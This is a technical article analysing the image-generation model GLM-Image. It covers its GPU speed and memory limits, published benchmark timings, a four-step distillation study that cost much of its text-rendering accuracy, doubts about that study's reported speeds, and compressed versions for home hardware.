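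The module is slow because it can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. For each token, the GPU has to read all 9 billion parameters from memory, which is 18 GB at two bytes each. An A100 reads at most about 2,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 9 milliseconds. The 1,281 tokens for a picture of this size take at least 11.5 seconds.

The decoder handles all 4,096 patches at once, so its limit is arithmetic. A run of the network needs roughly two operations per parameter for each patch, and guidance requires two runs per step:

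2 × 2 × 7 billion × 4,096 ≈ 115 trillion operations

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second. A step therefore takes at least 0.37 seconds, and 50 steps at least 18.

Z.ai's repository page for *GLM-Image* gives timings for NVIDIA's H100. *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion*, an August 2026 engineering post by LMSYS, covers Huawei's Ascend chips without specifying which one. The post compares the standard Hugging Face code with SGLang, a program for running AI models on servers.

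| Hardware | Software | Planning (seconds) | Denoising (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Hugging Face | – | – | 64.3 |
| Two A800s | vLLM-Omni | 24.7 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| One Ascend chip | Hugging Face | 122.8 | 31.6 | 154.6 |
| One Ascend chip | SGLang | 46.6 | 31.6 | 78.3 |
| Four Ascend chips | SGLang | 26.1 | 9.0 | 35.2 |

On one Ascend chip, SGLang halved the total time by running the autoregressive module more efficiently, as it would a language model. The decoder took exactly as long as before. vLLM-Omni's *GLM-Image Benchmarks* reports a similar gain on unspecified GPUs, from 72.6 seconds with the Hugging Face code to 35.0 seconds with vLLM-Omni's.

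New software can have its own faults, though. NVIDIA's *vLLM-Omni Disaggregated Multi-Stage Serving*, which explains how to run the model's two halves as separate processes, calls its support for GLM-Image experimental and warns of garbled output for some prompts and sizes. Anyone who tests spelling on such a setup should first compare its output with the standard code's.

A busy service can save more by planning many pictures together, because the chip then reads the parameters once for the whole group. In LMSYS's tests, 32 plans took 33.2 seconds, compared with 20.4 for one. Grouping doesn't help the decoder, which needed 34 times as long per step for 32 pictures as for one. LMSYS therefore used two of 16 chips for planning and ran the decoder on the other 14, with one picture at a time on each. The system finished 0.74 pictures per second, up from 0.2 when the pictures went through the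 decoder one after another.

Larger pictures take much longer to generate. On Z.ai's H100, a picture took 27 seconds at 512 pixels a side, 64 at 1,024 and 253 at 2,048. Users who need legible small print may have to wait about four minutes per attempt. The rerun of BizGenEval's 160 charts and scientific figures at 2,048 pixels would take only about 11 hours on one H100.

Self-hosting the model isn't necessarily cheaper than using Z.ai's API. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a picture that takes 64 seconds costs 3.6 cents, more than twice the API price of 1.5 cents. In Z.ai's table, making four pictures together took 108 seconds, or 27 seconds each, which would lower the cost to 1.5 cents per picture, the same as the API price.

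### How much memory it needs

At two bytes each, 16 billion parameters take up 32 GB, close to the 33 GB that vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-Image* gives for the downloaded weights. Z.ai measured a peak of 37.8 GB at 1,024 pixels a side and 45.1 GB at 2,048. vLLM-Omni's *GLM-Image Online Serving* splits the load between two GPUs by default, with about 18 GiB for the autoregressive module, plus some working memory, and 20 GiB for the decoder. (A GiB is 7% larger than a GB.)

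Some published requirements are much higher than this. Z.ai's original instructions required a single GPU with more than 80 GB of memory, or several GPUs. In an early draft of vLLM-Omni's guide to running the model on A800s, nainiu258 (2026) put total memory use on a single card at about 72 GB. Most of the difference is probably memory that the software reserves but doesn't need, since vLLM-Omni by default reserves 60% of a card's memory for the autoregressive module.

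Z.ai's model card for GLM-Image listed a requirement of 80 GB of GPU memory until January 2026, when an edit lowered it to about 23 GB. The lower figure assumes offloading, which keeps each part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory until the GPU needs it. The model then just fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, but runs more slowly. Alibaba's Z-Image-Turbo is much lighter. According to *Z-Image*, it fits in 16 GB and makes a picture in under a second on an H800, a GPU related to the H100.

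### Cutting 50 steps to four

Using fewer steps speeds up the decoder, but a decoder trained for many small steps does badly with a few large ones. Wen and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". The teacher was GLM-Image's original decoder, and the student was a copy that makes a picture in four steps from the same semantic tokens and encoded letters. The team left the autoregressive module and the glyph encoder unchanged.

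During training, the student makes a picture, the software adds noise to it, and two networks estimate how to make the result more likely. One is the frozen teacher, whose estimate points towards pictures the teacher would make. The other network keeps retraining on the student's output, so its estimate points towards pictures the student already makes. Training shifts the student's pictures in the direction of the difference,

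Δs = s_teacher − s_student,

which shrinks as the two kinds of picture become alike.

Wen and colleagues also added a penalty to stop the student from reacting much more strongly to small changes in some noisy pictures than in others. If r is the strength of its reaction and a is a running average of r, the penalty is the average of (r − a)². The student takes only four steps, each of which makes a large change, so an erratic reaction can do a lot of damage. The best weight for the penalty gave a word accuracy of 0.50, while weights ten times smaller and ten times larger gave 0.45 and 0.46.

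Text training had three stages, which covered general scenes, then short pieces of text, then dense layouts. The team generated synthetic examples by placing English or Chinese text on whiteboards, blackboards, billboards and screens. In the most successful version, they mixed these with the teacher's pictures, in which the lettering has realistic lighting, materials and perspective. The second stage used eleven teacher pictures for every synthetic one.

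The table compares results on CVTG-2K and on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. TDM is an existing distillation method.

| Version | Steps | Word accuracy | Word accuracy, five text regions | Edit similarity | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 0.9116 | 0.8975 | 0.9557 | 0.88 |
| TDM | 4 | 0.1690 | 0.1194 | 0.4265 | 0.81 |
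| Student without text training | 4 | 0.1457 | 0.0951 | 0.3717 | – |
| Student with synthetic text | 4 | 0.2086 | 0.1691 | 0.5050 | – |
| Student with synthetic text and teacher pictures | 4 | 0.5045 | 0.4022 | 0.7130 | 0.84 |

The TDM version lost 81% of its word accuracy but only 8% of its GenEval score, so a user who judged it by pictures without text might think the speedup had done little damage. The best student also kept most of the composition, but it got half the words wrong overall and 60% wrong in pictures with five text regions. If errors were independent, about one in a thousand of its ten-word posters would be flawless, compared with 40% of the original's.

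### What the letters depend on

GLM-Image's spelling depends on how its decoder turns the plan and glyph codes into strokes, as well as on the plan and codes themselves. All the four-step versions received both in the same form as the original, but still misspelled at least half the words.

The spacing of the steps may explain why. If the student uses the original's formula, its last step starts from a mixture that is still 52% noise and must produce the finished picture in one jump. The original covers the same stretch in about twelve steps. A large object can still look right after a small error in that jump, but a thin stroke may end up in the wrong place or disappear, and no later step can correct it.

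Better training data raised word accuracy from 0.15 to 0.50 without adding a step, so the number of steps isn't the whole explanation. The first student may have done poorly partly because it saw too little text in training. To isolate the effect of the steps, someone could run the original decoder with 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps and score each set of pictures on CVTG-2K. This would require no training and would also show how far users can safely lower the number of steps.

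Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen-Image, which has neither semantic tokens nor a glyph encoder. Its word accuracy fell from 0.8288 to 0.3554 without text training and recovered to 0.6395 with it, while its GenEval score fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Lettering therefore got much worse than composition did in both designs, and GLM-Image's extra guidance did not visibly protect its text. GLM-Image lost more accuracy than Qwen-Image, but the two students had different text training, so the design may not be the cause.

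Other models have lost much less.

| Model | Steps in the short version | Word accuracy, full version | Word accuracy, short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 8 | 0.867 | 0.859 |
| SeFi-Image-5B | 4 | 0.878 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-Image | 4 | 0.829 | 0.640 |
| GLM-Image | 4 | 0.912 | 0.505 |

The SeFi-Image scores come from *SeFi-Image* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also found that taking fewer steps hurt text more than composition. The model's composition score on GenEval fell by only 0.01, and the paper attributes the larger loss in text to the extra denoising that fine characters need. Z-Image-Turbo, the few-step version of Z-Image, lost less than one point, so a model can take far fewer steps and still render text well. But eight steps may be near the limit for dense text. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) cut Z-Image-Turbo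 from eight steps to two and found that dense text became less reliable.

GLM-Image might therefore do much better with an eight-step student. Z-Image-Turbo was also trained with reinforcement learning after distillation, while Wen and colleagues used none. A natural next experiment would be to reward the student for text that OCR can read, as Z.ai did with the original decoder.

### Is 5.8 seconds plausible?

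Wen and colleagues report that the original model takes 5.818 seconds per picture on an A100 and the student takes 1.742. Both need 40 GB of memory, because distillation removes no parameters. The original's time is less than a tenth of vLLM-Omni's measurement on two A800s, and far below every LMSYS timing in the first table.

The reported times are also too short for an A100. The student model takes 46 fewer steps and 4.076 fewer seconds, which implies 0.089 seconds per step and leaves only 1.39 seconds for everything else, including generating the 1,281 tokens. An A100 needs at least 0.37 seconds for a step and 11.5 seconds for the tokens. The figures therefore can't be the time one A100 takes to make one picture at this size with uncompressed parameters, although the paper describes them that way and says they include the planning.

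Several GPUs may have worked in parallel, with the time averaged over all the finished pictures. The team trained on eight GPUs, and multiplying 0.089 by eight gives 0.71 seconds per step, close to the 0.68 measured on the A800s. This is only a guess, and the planning would still be suspiciously fast.

The claimed speedup of 3.34 times depends on the timings, but the spelling results don't. On the A800s, going from 50 steps to four would save about 31 of the 61 seconds, so the model would be only about twice as fast. Planning would take most of the remaining time.

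For pictures with text, even that gain can disappear once users have to retry. If each word succeeds or fails independently and users repeat a prompt until every word is right, a two-word sign would take the original about 74 seconds on average and the student about 118. A single word would take them nearly the same time. The student makes more sense for rough drafts or pictures without text.

### Smaller versions for home computers

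Storing each parameter with fewer bits saves memory without changing the number of steps. Disty0's *GLM-Image-SDNQ-4bit-dynamic* uses as few as four bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. The software tries different formats for each layer until the rounding error falls below a set limit. But a small average error in the parameters doesn't guarantee correct spelling, and Disty0 reports no test of how well this version renders text.

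*GLM-Image — Core AI*, a version for Apple computers, stores most parameters in eight bits and takes up 19.7 GB on disk. On an M4 Max, it makes a 1,024-pixel picture in about 4.5 minutes with 20 steps, or 2.5 minutes with 12. Its developer says the 12-step pictures are nearly indistinguishable from the 20-step ones. This doesn't show whether fewer steps harm text rendering, the feature Z.ai promotes most, because this version leaves out the glyph encoder and the developer asks users to avoid quoted text.

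Testing a compressed version properly would take only about three days on one H100. At about a minute per picture, running all 2,000 CVTG-2K prompts would take roughly a day and a half, and running them again on the uncompressed model as a control would double that.
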